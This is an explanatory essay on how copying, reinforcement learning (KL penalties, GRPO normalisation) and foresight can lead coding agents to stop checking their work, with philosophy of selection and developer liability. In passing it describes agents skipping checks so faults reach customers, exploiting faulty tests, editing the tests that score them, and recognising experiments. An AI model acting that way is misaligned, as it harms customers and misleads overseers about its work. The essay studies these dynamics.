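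Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reduces the behaviour without eliminating it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives a non-zero probability to every action that had one at the start. In the population model, new variation also kept some of the behaviour, but the amount was inversely proportional to the cost. Under a KL penalty, the remaining odds fall exponentially with the cost, so a behaviour ten times as costly can be thousands of times rarer.

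A real network may miss this optimum because it cannot represent every distribution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when *β* is small, any gain in valid answers outweighs staying close to the starting policy. A network can often gain validity most easily by concentrating on a few outputs it can reproduce reliably. It can then lose variety that the formula would have preserved.

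Many training runs omit the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the penalty originally kept a network near the kind of text on which a learned reward model was accurate. Training for mathematics and code typically uses fixed rules to check answers, so this reason no longer applies, and removing the penalty saves memory and computation. Liu and colleagues set *β* to zero throughout, which leaves nothing in the objective to keep a costly behaviour near its starting probability.

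### Rewards compared within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning models, became a standard method for this kind of training. The network attempts each task several times, and each attempt receives an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then makes attempts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

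Suppose eight attempts at a task all succeed, and four of them include a check that lowers their reward from 1 to 0.95. The average reward is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are +1 for the unchecked attempts and −1 for the checked ones. If the check lowered the reward by 0.0005 instead of 0.05, the advantages would be the same. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that with groups of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference in reward.

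Checking lowers an attempt's advantage much less when success also varies. If two attempts succeed without a check, two succeed with one, two fail without one and two fail with one, the rewards are 1, 0.95, 0 and −0.05. Their standard deviation is about 0.5, which gives advantages of 1.05, 0.95, −0.95 and −1.05. Checking now lowers an attempt's advantage by only 0.1, compared with 2 in the group where every attempt succeeded. Differences in scale between rewards can be much larger in practice. In one example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one of three rewards accounts for about 91 per cent of the quantity that determines the divisor.

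The pressure on a small cost therefore depends on how often a group's attempts all succeed or all fail. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate this frequency for rewards of 1 and 0. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, a group of *G* attempts is unanimous with probability *q*^*G* + (1 − *q*)^*G*. Across the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math dataset, 44 per cent of groups of eight are unanimous. These groups have no effect on training when success is the only reward, but when the reward also includes a small cost, they push against the costly behaviour at full strength. At Big-Math's rate, most of the pressure against checking would come from tasks on which attempts differed only in whether they checked.

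Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed a related effect with a small bonus instead of a cost. Wang trained language models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters as agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agents earned 10 points for success and a small bonus for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, dividing by the standard deviation enlarged the differences in this bonus to the size of a normal training signal. The success rate ended at 1 per cent or less with all three bonus coefficients Wang tried (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1). The agents settled into situations they could predict almost perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Removing only the division restored performance to the level of training without the bonus.

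Wang's preprint has a single author and uses fairly small models, but the comparison that removes one step from the calculation is strong evidence about the cause. The effect occurs only when the small reward varies more within the group than any other term, such as a penalty for invalid actions.

Division by the standard deviation can also overwhelm the penalty for leaving the starting policy. GRPO's version of that penalty has a different gradient from the ordinary KL divergence, and Vojnovic and Yun derive the policies at which training comes to rest. When checking is the only difference between attempts and the groups are large, their analysis implies

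starting probability ÷ final probability = 1 + √((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) ÷ *β*

where *p* is the final probability of checking. The cost does not appear in the formula. With *β* = 0.04, the default that Vojnovic and Yun report for a widely used training library, checking falls from 50 per cent to about 0.04 per cent. The ordinary penalised optimum for a cost of 0.05 was 22 per cent.

Several later methods omit the division. Liu and colleagues dropped it from Dr. GRPO, their variant, because it gives extra weight to tasks that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Without it, a checked attempt scores 0.05 below an otherwise identical unchecked one in every group. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that omitting the division made text better and more varied when a learned model supplied the rewards, but had little effect when rewards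 were sparse and free of noise. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a study of arithmetic puzzles, the division generally worsened final performance.

Other methods change the normalisation in ways that could amplify a small penalty. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them up. If engineers enter the penalty for checking as a separate reward, a penalty of 0.05 and a success worth 1 end up with the same spread within the group. The penalty then matters as much as success unless the engineers weight the two rewards differently.

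The update rule can penalise a behaviour even when the reward does not. Checks make responses longer, and the original GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. According to Liu and colleagues, this favours short responses among correct ones and long responses among incorrect ones. The division would therefore discourage checking on tasks the network usually solves and encourage it on tasks the network usually fails. Dr. GRPO removes this division.

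### Where the analogy with a population breaks down

A network cannot learn from behaviour that never occurs in training. Liu and colleagues make this point about correct answers, noting that if the starting policy never produces one, it gets no reward signal to learn from. The same limit can preserve a costly behaviour. Suppose the network omits the check once in a million attempts, and training consists of 10,000 tasks with eight attempts each. There is a 92 per cent chance that no attempt will omit the check, in which case no comparison between attempts can show that omitting it earns more reward. In the population model, modified copies introduced new behaviours. Here they must come from the network's own randomness, unless engineers add examples or change the prompts.

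The limit would also slow the return of checking if a new score began to reward it. When the probability of checking has fallen to 1 per cent, 92 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no checked attempt. These groups exert no direct pressure against checking, but they could not reinforce it either.

A gradient update is also directed, because it uses the scored attempts to calculate which way to change every parameter. It can therefore make omitting the check more probable in thousands of situations at once, whereas selection among agents has to wait for a modified copy to appear before keeping or discarding it. Gradient updates can also separate traits that whole-agent copying keeps together. In the population model, checking could spread because all the checking agents had inherited a better planning method. In a single network, if planning and checking vary independently, some attempts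 will combine good planning with no check, and those will score highest. If the network nearly always plans and checks together, the two remain linked, because GRPO gives every part of an attempt the same advantage. Population-based training combines both processes by applying gradient updates within each network and copying whole networks at longer intervals.

The largest difference from a population is that behaviours in one network share parameters. Removing one agent from a population leaves the policies of the others unchanged, but an update that makes one behaviour less probable in a network also changes others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measure this effect as a coupling between pairs of attempts. For each attempt, they calculate the direction of parameter change that would make it more probable. Reinforcing one attempt also makes the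 other more probable if their directions are similar, and less probable if they are opposed. In a 7-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems, attempts that used the same solution method were much more strongly coupled than attempts that used different methods, which were weakly or negatively coupled.

A network that learns to skip checks on routine tasks, where they only add time, may therefore also skip them on difficult tasks where a check would have raised its score. Coupling can also preserve a costly behaviour if the network uses much the same parameters for it as for a rewarded behaviour. A habit of exploiting faulty tests could spread to other work in the same way. The two-type model cannot predict any of these effects because it assigns one cost to one behaviour.

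Huang and colleagues argue that common methods tend to concentrate a network's probability on a single strategy per problem, and that this eventually destroys its accuracy. In their experiments with two families of models, accuracy rose and then fell abruptly under five training recipes, including one with a KL penalty. They prove that a fixed penalty cannot prevent the concentration when the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies is large compared with *β*. This agrees with the factor exp(−*c*/*β*). Their proof that training concentrates probability depends on particular relations between step size and response length, and they expect some runs to escape the collapse.

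The proposed remedy resembles deliberately supplying new variants. Another language model lists several solution methods for each problem in advance. The network has to attempt all of them during training, and an added term keeps any one method from growing much faster than the rest. This improved on standard methods by up to 13.4 percentage points.

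## Selection, incentive, intent and malice

A fall in the share of agents that check looks much the same on a chart whatever the cause. The process may copy checkers less often, or training may make each agent less likely to check. The agents may work out that checking reduces their output, or the company that runs them may want the checks gone. Only the last two causes involve intent, and neither has to involve malice.

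An agent has *intent* when it represents an outcome as a goal and that goal guides its choice of action. *Malice* is the intent to harm someone. An *incentive* is the extra reward an agent would get by acting one way rather than another, and it exists whether or not the agent represents it. From the first day, the coding agents have an incentive to skip the check.

### Four ways a check can disappear

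In the population model, no agent changes its behaviour. Checkers keep checking but leave fewer copies, so the check disappears. Nobody intends this or acts out of malice, since the agents do not aim at it and the engineers want working software. The simulated laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model, which never cheat, are another example. Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, likewise writes that selfishness requires neither malice nor sentience.

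Reinforcement changes the agents themselves, because the reward for skipping the check makes them more likely to skip it again. Psychologists call this the Law of Effect. Dennett (1974) describes it as closely analogous to natural selection, with a "population" of stimulus-response pairs in place of organisms. *Explanation by Consequences and Natural Selection* points out that the consequences of a recurrent behaviour on one occasion can help to cause it on a later one. Today's reward for skipping the check can therefore help to cause later skips, though it cannot cause today's.

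Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes, which come just before a behaviour, from structuring causes, which explain why the trigger has that effect. When an agent submits code without testing it, finishing the code is the triggering cause. The history of reward is the structuring cause, because it explains why finished code now leads to submission and no longer to a test. The agent need not represent this history, and nobody aims to eliminate the test.

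An agent with foresight skips the check on purpose. It predicts that spending time on the check would lower its score, so it leaves the check out. The faults that reach customers are a side effect, which the agent may or may not foresee. Malice would require the agent to skip the check *so that* faults reach someone. If checking began to raise the score, an agent that wanted a higher score would start checking again, while a malicious one would keep skipping the check even though its score suffered.

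Finally, a designer may want the check gone, perhaps because tests use expensive computing time. The agents may know nothing about the designer's goal. The designer is malicious only if they want the faults themselves, for instance to damage a customer's business. The designer also needs a way to get rid of the check, such as telling the agents to skip it, removing the testing tool or penalising tests in the score. A penalty works through copying or reinforcement, so evidence of selection does not rule out a designer who wanted the result.

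### Selection for and selection of

When the checks disappear, faulty software becomes more common, even though the process does not favour faults. The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced a distinction in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that explains why, and illustrated it with a child's toy. Discs divide a closed cylinder into levels, and each disc has smaller holes than the one above, so shaking the toy sorts the balls inside by size. The smallest balls, which reach the bottom, all happen to be green. Sober calls this selection *for* small size, which results in selection *of* green balls.

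Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, defines selection for a trait as occurring in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. In his example, some organisms in a population have hearts, which pump blood and also make thumping noises. If hearts spread because pumping blood helps organisms survive, the noises become just as common as the pumping, even though there was no selection for them.

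By this definition, there is selection of agents that hand in faulty code but no selection for faults, because faults do not affect the score. Skipping the check raises the score by saving time, so an agent that skipped it and happened to write flawless code would leave just as many copies as one whose code was faulty.

Sober describes how geneticists separate the effects of two genes that always occur together: they knock out one, then the other, then both, and compare the results. Engineers could separate the effects of lost time and unrepaired faults in a similar way. One version of the coding agent could run the test but repair nothing, losing the time and keeping the faults. Another could skip the test and have its faults repaired by something else, without losing any time. If the first handed in 95 tasks and the second 100, the lost time would be the cause of the lower score, and the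 faults would only be correlated with the higher one.

In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that selection can be for only one of two traits that always occur together. A claim that selection was for one trait and not the other implies something about cases that never arose. In Fodor's version of the toy, which Sober quotes, a filter with round holes lets through only round marbles, all of them red. The filter sorts for shape because green round marbles would also have gone through, had there been any. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection could support such claims only if it had intentions or if there were laws about it, and that neither is the case.

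Sober agrees that selection is mindless. But he argues that whether a trait causes greater reproductive success doesn't depend on any mind noticing it, and that experiments can find out whether it does. He also thinks that mathematical biology contains plenty of suitable generalisations. In a simple case of Fisher's sex-ratio model, for example, an excess of males produces selection for having daughters. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that whether a trait helps depends heavily on context. Sober answers that the gravitational force on the earth also depends on many bodies, and there are still laws of gravity.

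The argument is easier to settle for the coding agents because engineers wrote the scoring rule and can calculate what an agent with any combination of traits would score.

The toy is also a poor model of selection because its balls leave no copies. *From Toys to Games* argues against seeing natural selection as a filter. Shaking the cylinder a second time adds nothing, whereas copying agents every night turns a small difference into a large one.

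### What selection explains about one agent

Another of Sober's examples from 1984 is a classroom in which every child reads at third-grade level. One explanation describes how each child learned to read. Another is that the school admitted only children at that level. According to Sober, the admission rule explains why the room contains these children instead of others, but not why Sally, one of them, reads at that level. He drew the same conclusion about natural selection, which in his view explains the make-up of a population but never why an individual has one trait rather than another.

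The philosopher Karen Neander disagreed, because selection is cumulative. Suppose a fast working method requires two modifications, and the second appears in one copy in a thousand. If a single agent has the first modification, the second will appear in its line about once in a thousand rounds. If selection has already spread the first to all thousand agents, the second will appear about once a round. Selection has then helped create the method, and later agents have it because they inherited it. *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* sides with Sober, on the grounds that mutation typically causes each modification and selection then preserves it.

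In his 1995 reply to Neander, Sober argues that different selection could have given an organism different genes only by changing which of its ancestors survived and reproduced, and that with different ancestors the organism would never have existed. Helgeson (2012), in *Why you have one trait rather than another*, defends Sober with the example of a runaway trolley. Someone pulls a lever, and the trolley kills one worker instead of five. Pulling the lever explains why one died rather than five, and the death explains why there was a funeral rather than none. But pulling the lever does not explain why there was a funeral rather than none, since otherwise there would have been five funerals. Helgeson argues that Neander's chain of explanations fails at the same step.

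The matter remains open. In a later article, *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions*, Helgeson argues that both sides need a theory of what makes someone the same individual in an alternative history.

The dispute helps to separate copying from reinforcement in artificial agents. If the score had favoured checking from the start, copying would have filled the thousand places with different agents, and a given non-checking agent would probably never have existed. Under reinforcement, the same network would have learned to check. Its reward history therefore explains why it skips the check, just as lessons explain why Sally can read. This assumes that a network remains the same individual through thousands of updates. Engineers usually describe networks this way, but other descriptions are possible.

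### Reasons that nobody has

Some ground-nesting birds flutter away from an approaching predator as if they had a broken wing, and the predator follows them and misses the chicks. The reason for this behaviour can be written as a chain of thought about what the predator wants and believes, but the bird need not have had any such thought. Daniel Dennett calls this kind of reason a *free-floating rationale*. It explains why selection preserved the behaviour, though neither the bird nor its ancestors ever represented it.

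Skipping the check has a free-floating rationale too. It saves time, so agents that skip it finish more tasks and are copied more. A sentence like "the agents skip the check in order to score higher" can describe either this rationale or the agents' own purpose, and the two are easy to confuse.

The objection that the idea is redundant seems right. Anyone who knows how behaviour affects copying can already predict what will spread, and adding a reason that nobody holds does not improve the prediction. The rationale is still a convenient summary of why a trait spread, provided that nobody mistakes it for something in the agent.

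Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) named the wider class of *invisible-hand explanations*, which show how something that looks designed came about without anyone intending it. The pattern can come from a filtering process, which lets through only things that fit it, or from an equilibrium process, in which each part adjusts to the others until the pattern results. If a population of coding agents has lost every time-consuming precaution, copying in proportion to output would explain the loss as filtering, though it might look like the work of a manager cutting costs. Nozick also described the reverse, a *hidden-hand explanation*, which traces apparently unconnected facts to somebody's design.

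In *Invisible-hand explanations* (1978), Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes two forms of such explanation. An aggregate explanation shows how the actions of many individuals add up to a pattern that nobody aimed at. A functional-evolutionary explanation uses some process of selection, and the pattern's contribution to a larger system, to show why the pattern persists once it exists. In *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, Curren objects that no single form of explanation can do everything Ullmann-Margalit asks of the aggregate form, and assigns part of that task to "genetic" explanations, which concern origins.

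For the coding agents, a model in which checks disappear without intent shows only that they could disappear that way. Finding out how they disappeared in a particular company requires evidence about that company.

### Firms that look like maximisers

Economists had argued about a similar question since 1950. Most economic models assume that firms maximise profits with full knowledge of their technology and prices (Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that economists could do without this assumption, because profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, whether reasoning or luck produced the result.

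The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) discusses his best-known illustration, in which many drivers leave Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the cars on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit their drivers with foresight. If the petrol then moves to another road, the cars stranded there start up again. The pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed route.

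In a passage quoted in Athenarium's *Uncertainty and the guide to action*, Alchian calls individual motivation and foresight sufficient but not necessary, and adds that he is not arguing that they are absent. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, go further and take him to show that firms *cannot* maximise profits under uncertainty, though economists can model them as if they did.

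Surviving firms do not always resemble profit maximisers. Alchian's criterion is a positive profit, so a firm with a mediocre method survives if its competitors are worse. Sidney Winter later raised the more basic problem that Alchian had not explained how successful behaviour persists and spreads. A firm that sets a good price by luck may set a bad one next year. This is again the requirement of heredity, which the coding agents meet and firms may not.

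Edith Penrose objected in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952) that Alchian's analogy leaves out deliberate human decisions. Firms can change the market to suit themselves as well as be selected by it. She also argued that firms compete because people want profits, whereas organisms compete because they have more offspring than can survive. An account that drops the motive therefore cannot explain why firms compete. Alchian answered that the biology had only been a way of presenting the theory, which stood without it.

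Levallois (2011), in *Why Were Biological Analogies in Economics “a Bad Thing”?*, finds that Penrose also suspected such analogies of a conservative political bias, as in social Darwinism.

To answer her question about motive, the coding agents need not want anything, because the training process imposes the competition. Her point about changing the environment applies more strongly to them than to many firms, because a coding agent that can edit files may be able to alter the tests that determine its score. If it does, the assumption of a fixed reward fails.

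### Telling the causes apart

Copying, reinforcement and foresight should produce different results in experiments. The table assumes a cost of 0.05, copying in proportion to reward, and the simple policy gradient with a step size of 1.

| | Copying | Reinforcement | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved versions of one lineage | Check at a constant rate | Check less and less | May check less although the network is unchanged |
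| Incentive announced but not applied | No response | No response | Immediate response |
| New kind of task on which a check saves time | Agents still skip it | Agents still skip it at first | Agents check |
| Fall in checking from 50% to 1% | About 90 rounds | About 1,080 steps | Possible within a day |

To compare lineages, engineers would save every agent each night and later run the saved versions on identical tasks. The Price equation then splits the change into one term for copying and one for alteration. If the share of checkers falls from 50 to 40 per cent overnight, and checkers are copied 5 per cent less often than other agents, copying accounts for about 1.3 percentage points of the fall. The other 8.7 come from copies that behave differently from their originals.

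Even behaviour that biologists usually attribute to mutation and selection may change within lineages. In the simulations of *The self-organization of selfishness* (2023), agents learned within a single generation to exploit shared signals without contributing any. Two forms of free-riding emerged, and neither was a stable trait. Simon and Hessen argue more generally in *Selection as a Domain-General Evolutionary Process* that variety in a population depends on individual learning as well as natural selection.

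For a language model, this comparison cannot show whether a network that checks less has acquired a habit or a goal. If a single network runs all thousand agents, there may also be only one lineage to examine. A network can start skipping checks because its instructions or stored notes have changed, even if its parameters never change.

Engineers could use a false announcement to test whether agents respond to expected rewards or only to rewards they have received. They could tell half the agents that tomorrow's score will include a bonus for checked work, then leave the score unchanged. If behaviour changes only through copying or reinforcement, the announcement should have no effect, because both depend on the rewards agents actually receive. Agents that choose by expected reward should start checking their work at once, and stop when they learn there is no bonus.

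With a language model, a positive result is ambiguous because training has shaped how the model responds to text, and it may check more simply because the announcement mentions checking. A second message that mentions checking but promises a bonus for something else would help to exclude this, but not a learned habit of doing whatever a message says will earn a bonus. A negative result is also ambiguous, since the model may have disbelieved the announcement or recognised the experiment. A mention of the time saved in the model's written reasoning would not settle the matter either, because that reasoning may not have determined the action.

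A new situation can test whether agents skip checks because skipping was rewarded in the past or because they expect it to score well now. Suppose a new kind of task stops whenever the code contains a fault, and restarting it takes longer than checking the code. An agent that understands this and wants a high score will check on its first attempt, while agents with a fixed habit will keep skipping the check until copying or further training changes the population.

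This test works best when the situation is new to the agent, but few people know which situations a large language model's training included. Reinforcement can also teach a conditional rule, such as checking whenever a task description mentions restarts, and that rule gives the same result as foresight on this task. Failure also proves little, because an agent may have the goal but misjudge how long a restart takes.

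The speed of a change can rule out some explanations. For copying in proportion to reward to reduce checkers from 50 to 1 per cent overnight, checking would have to reduce fitness by about 99 per cent. If it reduces fitness by only 5 per cent, this kind of copying can't explain the drop. But strict truncation or one large gradient update can act much faster, and a language model can adapt to examples within a single conversation while its parameters stay fixed. So a sudden change does not demonstrate intent. Intentional change can also be slow, because an agent may need a long time to discover which behaviour is rewarded.

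None of these experiments can show whether a designer wanted the checks to disappear, because a designer can act through any of the other causes. Evidence of that intent comes from minutes, messages and the history of changes to the score. The designer's response to learning that the checks are disappearing is also evidence, though a designer who leaves the score alone may either want the checks gone or not care.

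### Intent can come from a process without it

Agents may have goals even if the training process that produced them has none. Human beings have goals, although the evolutionary process that produced them had none. *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) describes how a process without understanding produced minds able to work out the reasons for the adaptations of living things.

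Philosophers disagree about how much of our purposes comes from natural selection. Dennett has argued that human intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things, is derived from it much as a computer's is derived from its programmer. Nanay (2006), in *The biological plausibility of Dennett’s position*, objects that this argument rests on a misunderstanding of how selection works. The counterexample does not depend on who is right, because both accept that people have intentions.

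A small change to the coding example shows how selection could favour foresight. Suppose the scoring rule alternates, so that checking lowers an agent's score by 5 per cent one day and raises it by 5 per cent the next. Over two days, an agent that never checks has a fitness of 1, and one that always checks has 0.95 × 1.05, or 0.9975. A third agent reads the scoring rule every morning and checks only when doing so raises its score. If reading takes 1 per cent of its output each day, its fitness over the two days is 1.05 × 0.99², or about 1.029, so its lineage outgrows both others.

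With only two scoring rules, a simple conditional habit would work as well as a goal. If there are many rules and they keep changing, an agent that can work out from a description of the current rule what will score well has an advantage over one with a fixed list of responses. If the scoring never changed, reading the rule would itself be a costly behaviour, and selection would tend to remove it.

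An agent trained on reward may develop a goal other than reward. It may aim to finish tasks, or to win the approval of whoever reviews its work, if that aim happened to produce high scores in training. Selection for high scores favours whatever causes them, and several different goals may do so equally well.

### What a developer answers for

Someone can be responsible for a loss that nobody intended. Suppose faults in unchecked code cause a customer's payment system to fail. The agents may have had no intent, but a developer chose the score, and how much blame the developer deserves depends on what that person wanted and knew.

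A developer intends harm when they set the score in order to produce faulty code that will damage the customer. This is malice as defined above, even though the agents that produce the faults have none. One test is whether the developer would consider the plan a failure if the agents worked just as fast but made no faults, since a developer who wanted only speed would be pleased with that result.

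A developer foresees harm without intending it when they want speed and know that the checks will disappear and faults will reach customers. Many moral theories and legal systems treat this as less serious than intended harm, but they do not generally excuse it. If the developer knows only that there is a serious risk and takes it without good reason, lawyers call this recklessness. Knowingly letting the checks disappear is not always wrong, because the developer may also know that the customer tests every program before using it, which makes the agents' own checks unnecessary.

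Negligence covers a developer who did not foresee the harm but should have. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test in 1947, under which it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose it costs £50 a day to count how many agents still check, and without the count there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of a failure costing £1 million. The expected loss is £1,000 a day, so a developer who does not count is negligent by this test.

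What a developer should have foreseen depends on what could be known at the time. In the early rounds, when the share of checkers has barely fallen and the average score is rising, a developer might honestly believe that nothing is wrong. But it is easy to measure how much a check lowers an agent's score, and the model can use that figure to forecast the fall in the share of checkers. A developer who has that forecast, or who has watched the share fall, and still leaves the scoring unchanged can no longer claim ignorance of the losses that follow.

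## Behaviours that cost now and pay later

The two-type model assumed that checking brings no benefit in later rounds, but many precautions do eventually bring one. Whether selection keeps them depends on when the benefit arrives and on whether the failures they guard against affect agents one at a time or all at once.

### The horizon of selection

A later benefit does not affect selection until it appears in the reward, and by then few of the agents that gave up reward for it may be left. Population-based training, which copies whole networks at intervals, has this problem with the learning rate (step size). Lowering the rate improves a network's score at once, but doing so too early produces a worse network in the end. According to *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), the method lowers the rate from the start, while good hand-made schedules keep it high for much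 of training and produce better networks. The paper that introduced the method, *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), called it greedy and warned that populations of ten or fewer can get stuck. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) still describes greediness as a key weakness that several earlier variants had not addressed.

Selection can nevertheless have a longer horizon than the learning algorithm inside each agent. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The learning algorithm counted only the current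 step's reward, so it should learn to defect, and on its own it almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which replaced the worst fifth of the agents with copies of the best fifth. The rewards stayed the same, but large populations with short intervals between rounds of copying often learned to cooperate. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and frequent copying gives that agent more chances to spread.

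Cooperation spread even when the process copied agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous step too, and is receiving the benefit of that earlier move when the process scores it. They tested this explanation separately from the effect of a longer horizon. An outer process that maximised total reward over an interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. A short-sighted learner with no outer process, which could respond only to the correlation between successive moves, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. These runs used a specially chosen starting point, without which the learner always defected.

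Rotating the agents through different copies of the environment largely removed the effect, because the benefit of cooperating then went to whichever agent came next. A delayed benefit helps a behaviour spread only if it returns to the same agent or its copies. Rotation did not work in a simulated news service, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster. The tests were deliberately simple, and the policy in the dilemma had a single parameter. The results show that copying can lengthen a system's horizon, but not how often this happens in large models.

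### A failure that hits every agent at once

Suppose that checking lowers an agent's fitness from 1 to 0.95 in every round. In one round out of 20, a software library that all the agents use contains a serious fault. Agents that check catch it and stay at 0.95, while the fitness of the others falls to 0.2. The arithmetic mean over 20 rounds is 0.95 with the check and (19 × 1 + 0.2) ÷ 20 = 0.96 without it, so skipping the check looks slightly better.

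A lineage's size multiplies from round to round, so its growth depends on the geometric mean of its growth factors, the constant factor that would give the same result over the whole period. The geometric mean is 0.95 with the check and 0.923 without it. Over 20 rounds, lineages that check shrink to 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent of their original size, and the others shrink to 20 per cent. When the process fills the empty places in proportion to the lineages' remaining sizes, those that check end up with a larger share of the population.

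Over the 19 quiet rounds, the odds of checking fall to 0.95¹⁹, or 0.38, of their starting value. The failure then multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.2, or 4.75, so after 20 rounds they are 1.79 times what they were at the start. If half the agents check at the start, 27 per cent do just before the failure and 64 per cent just after it. Anyone who measured the share only during the quiet rounds would conclude that checking was disappearing.

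The expected number of copies is misleading here. Suppose each round has a 1 in 20 chance of a failure. Before the process fills the empty places, an unchecked agent leaves an average of 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 0.017, descendants after 100 rounds, nearly three times as many as a checking agent. But more than a third of that average comes from the 0.6 per cent of histories without a failure. In a typical history, with five failures, an unchecked agent leaves 0.0003 descendants, compared with 0.006 for a checking agent.

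Checking may still take a long time to spread. After 100 rounds, there is about a 26 per cent chance that too few failures have occurred for checkers to have increased their share of the population. After 1,000 rounds, the chance is below 1 per cent.

A long run of rounds without a failure can also eliminate checking before it brings any benefit. The chance of no failure in the next 60 rounds is 4.6 per cent. If that happens, the share of agents that check falls from one half to 4.4 per cent, which is less than one agent in a population of 20. Drift can remove the last few checkers even sooner. After that, a failure cannot bring checking back unless a modified copy reintroduces it.

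Larger populations are safer in this respect. If half the agents check at the start, their share has about a 15 per cent chance of ever dropping below one in 20, and about a 1.2 per cent chance of ever dropping below one in 1,000.

Now suppose that each agent uses different libraries, so that failures are independent. In a large population, about 5 per cent of the agents that don't check fail in every round, and the average fitness of that type stays at 0.96. The ratio of agents that check to agents that don't falls by about 1 per cent per round, so the share that check drops from 50 to 1 per cent in about 440 rounds. Each agent runs the same risk as before, but the agents that don't check no longer all fail in the same round.

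If failures are shared, checking wins in the long run when they occur more often than about once in 31 rounds. If failures are independent, they must hit each agent more often than once in 16 rounds. Shared failures are plausible for AI systems. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) points out that copies of a model may share weights, training infrastructure and computing resources, which makes them vulnerable to the same faults.

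### How the scoring rule can remove the protection

The advantage of checking under shared failures also depends on how often engineers copy the agents. Suppose they did so only every twentieth night, in proportion to each agent's total output since the last copying. An agent that didn't check would have handed in 19.2 days' worth of work and a checking agent 19, so checking would decline. Rewards add up between copying steps and multiply only across them, so a longer interval helps a behaviour whose benefit arrives late but can hurt one that protects against rare disasters.

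Reinforcement learning in a single network also adds up rewards. Under the exponentiated update with a step size of 1, the 19 quiet rounds multiply the odds of checking by exp(−0.95), or 0.39, and the failure multiplies them by exp(0.75), or 2.12. Together they reduce the odds by 18 per cent, so the network gradually stops checking, a behaviour that proportional copying would have preserved.

Group Relative Policy Optimization can select against such behaviours even more strongly. When attempts differ only in whether they include a check, the size of the reward difference has no effect, so training discourages the check in 19 rounds and encourages it in one, by the same amount each time.

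### Dividing a lineage between two behaviours

When failures are shared, a lineage can grow slightly faster if only some of its agents check. Lo and Zhao give a formula for the fastest-growing mixture, taken from earlier work by Brennan and Lo. For the shared library fault, the formula has about 75 per cent of agents checking. The lineage's average fitness is then 0.963 in a quiet round and 0.76 in a failure, and its geometric mean is 0.9514, compared with 0.95 for a lineage in which every agent checks. At that rate, the mixed lineage would take nearly 500 rounds to double in size relative to the other.

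The lineage gains from mixing only if the agents choose independently, so that the copies don't all make the same random choice each morning.

Biologists call this strategy bet-hedging. A desert plant does it when only some of its seeds germinate each year, so a drought cannot kill them all. The same mathematics underlies the Kelly criterion in gambling, which divides a stake among possible outcomes to maximise long-run growth.

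*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes agents that must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The environment rewards completing the task in 80 per cent of rounds and obeying the rule in the other 20 per cent. In each round, it rewards the same action for every copy. Agents that take that action leave a fixed number of copies, *m*, and the others leave none.

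An individual agent does best by always choosing the task, which earns a reward 80 per cent of the time. But if every agent in a lineage does so, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards obeying the rule, which happens in the fifth round on average. If a fraction *f* of the agents choose the task, the lineage grows by a factor of *mf* in task rounds and *m*(1 − *f*) in the others. Its average logarithmic growth is

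log *m* + 0.8 log *f* + 0.2 log(1 − *f*)

The lineage grows fastest when 0.8 ÷ *f* = 0.2 ÷ (1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.8, or an 80 to 20 split of its copies, although each copy then earns a reward only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time. If successful agents leave two copies each, this lineage grows by about 21 per cent per round in the long run, while one that splits its agents equally never changes in size.

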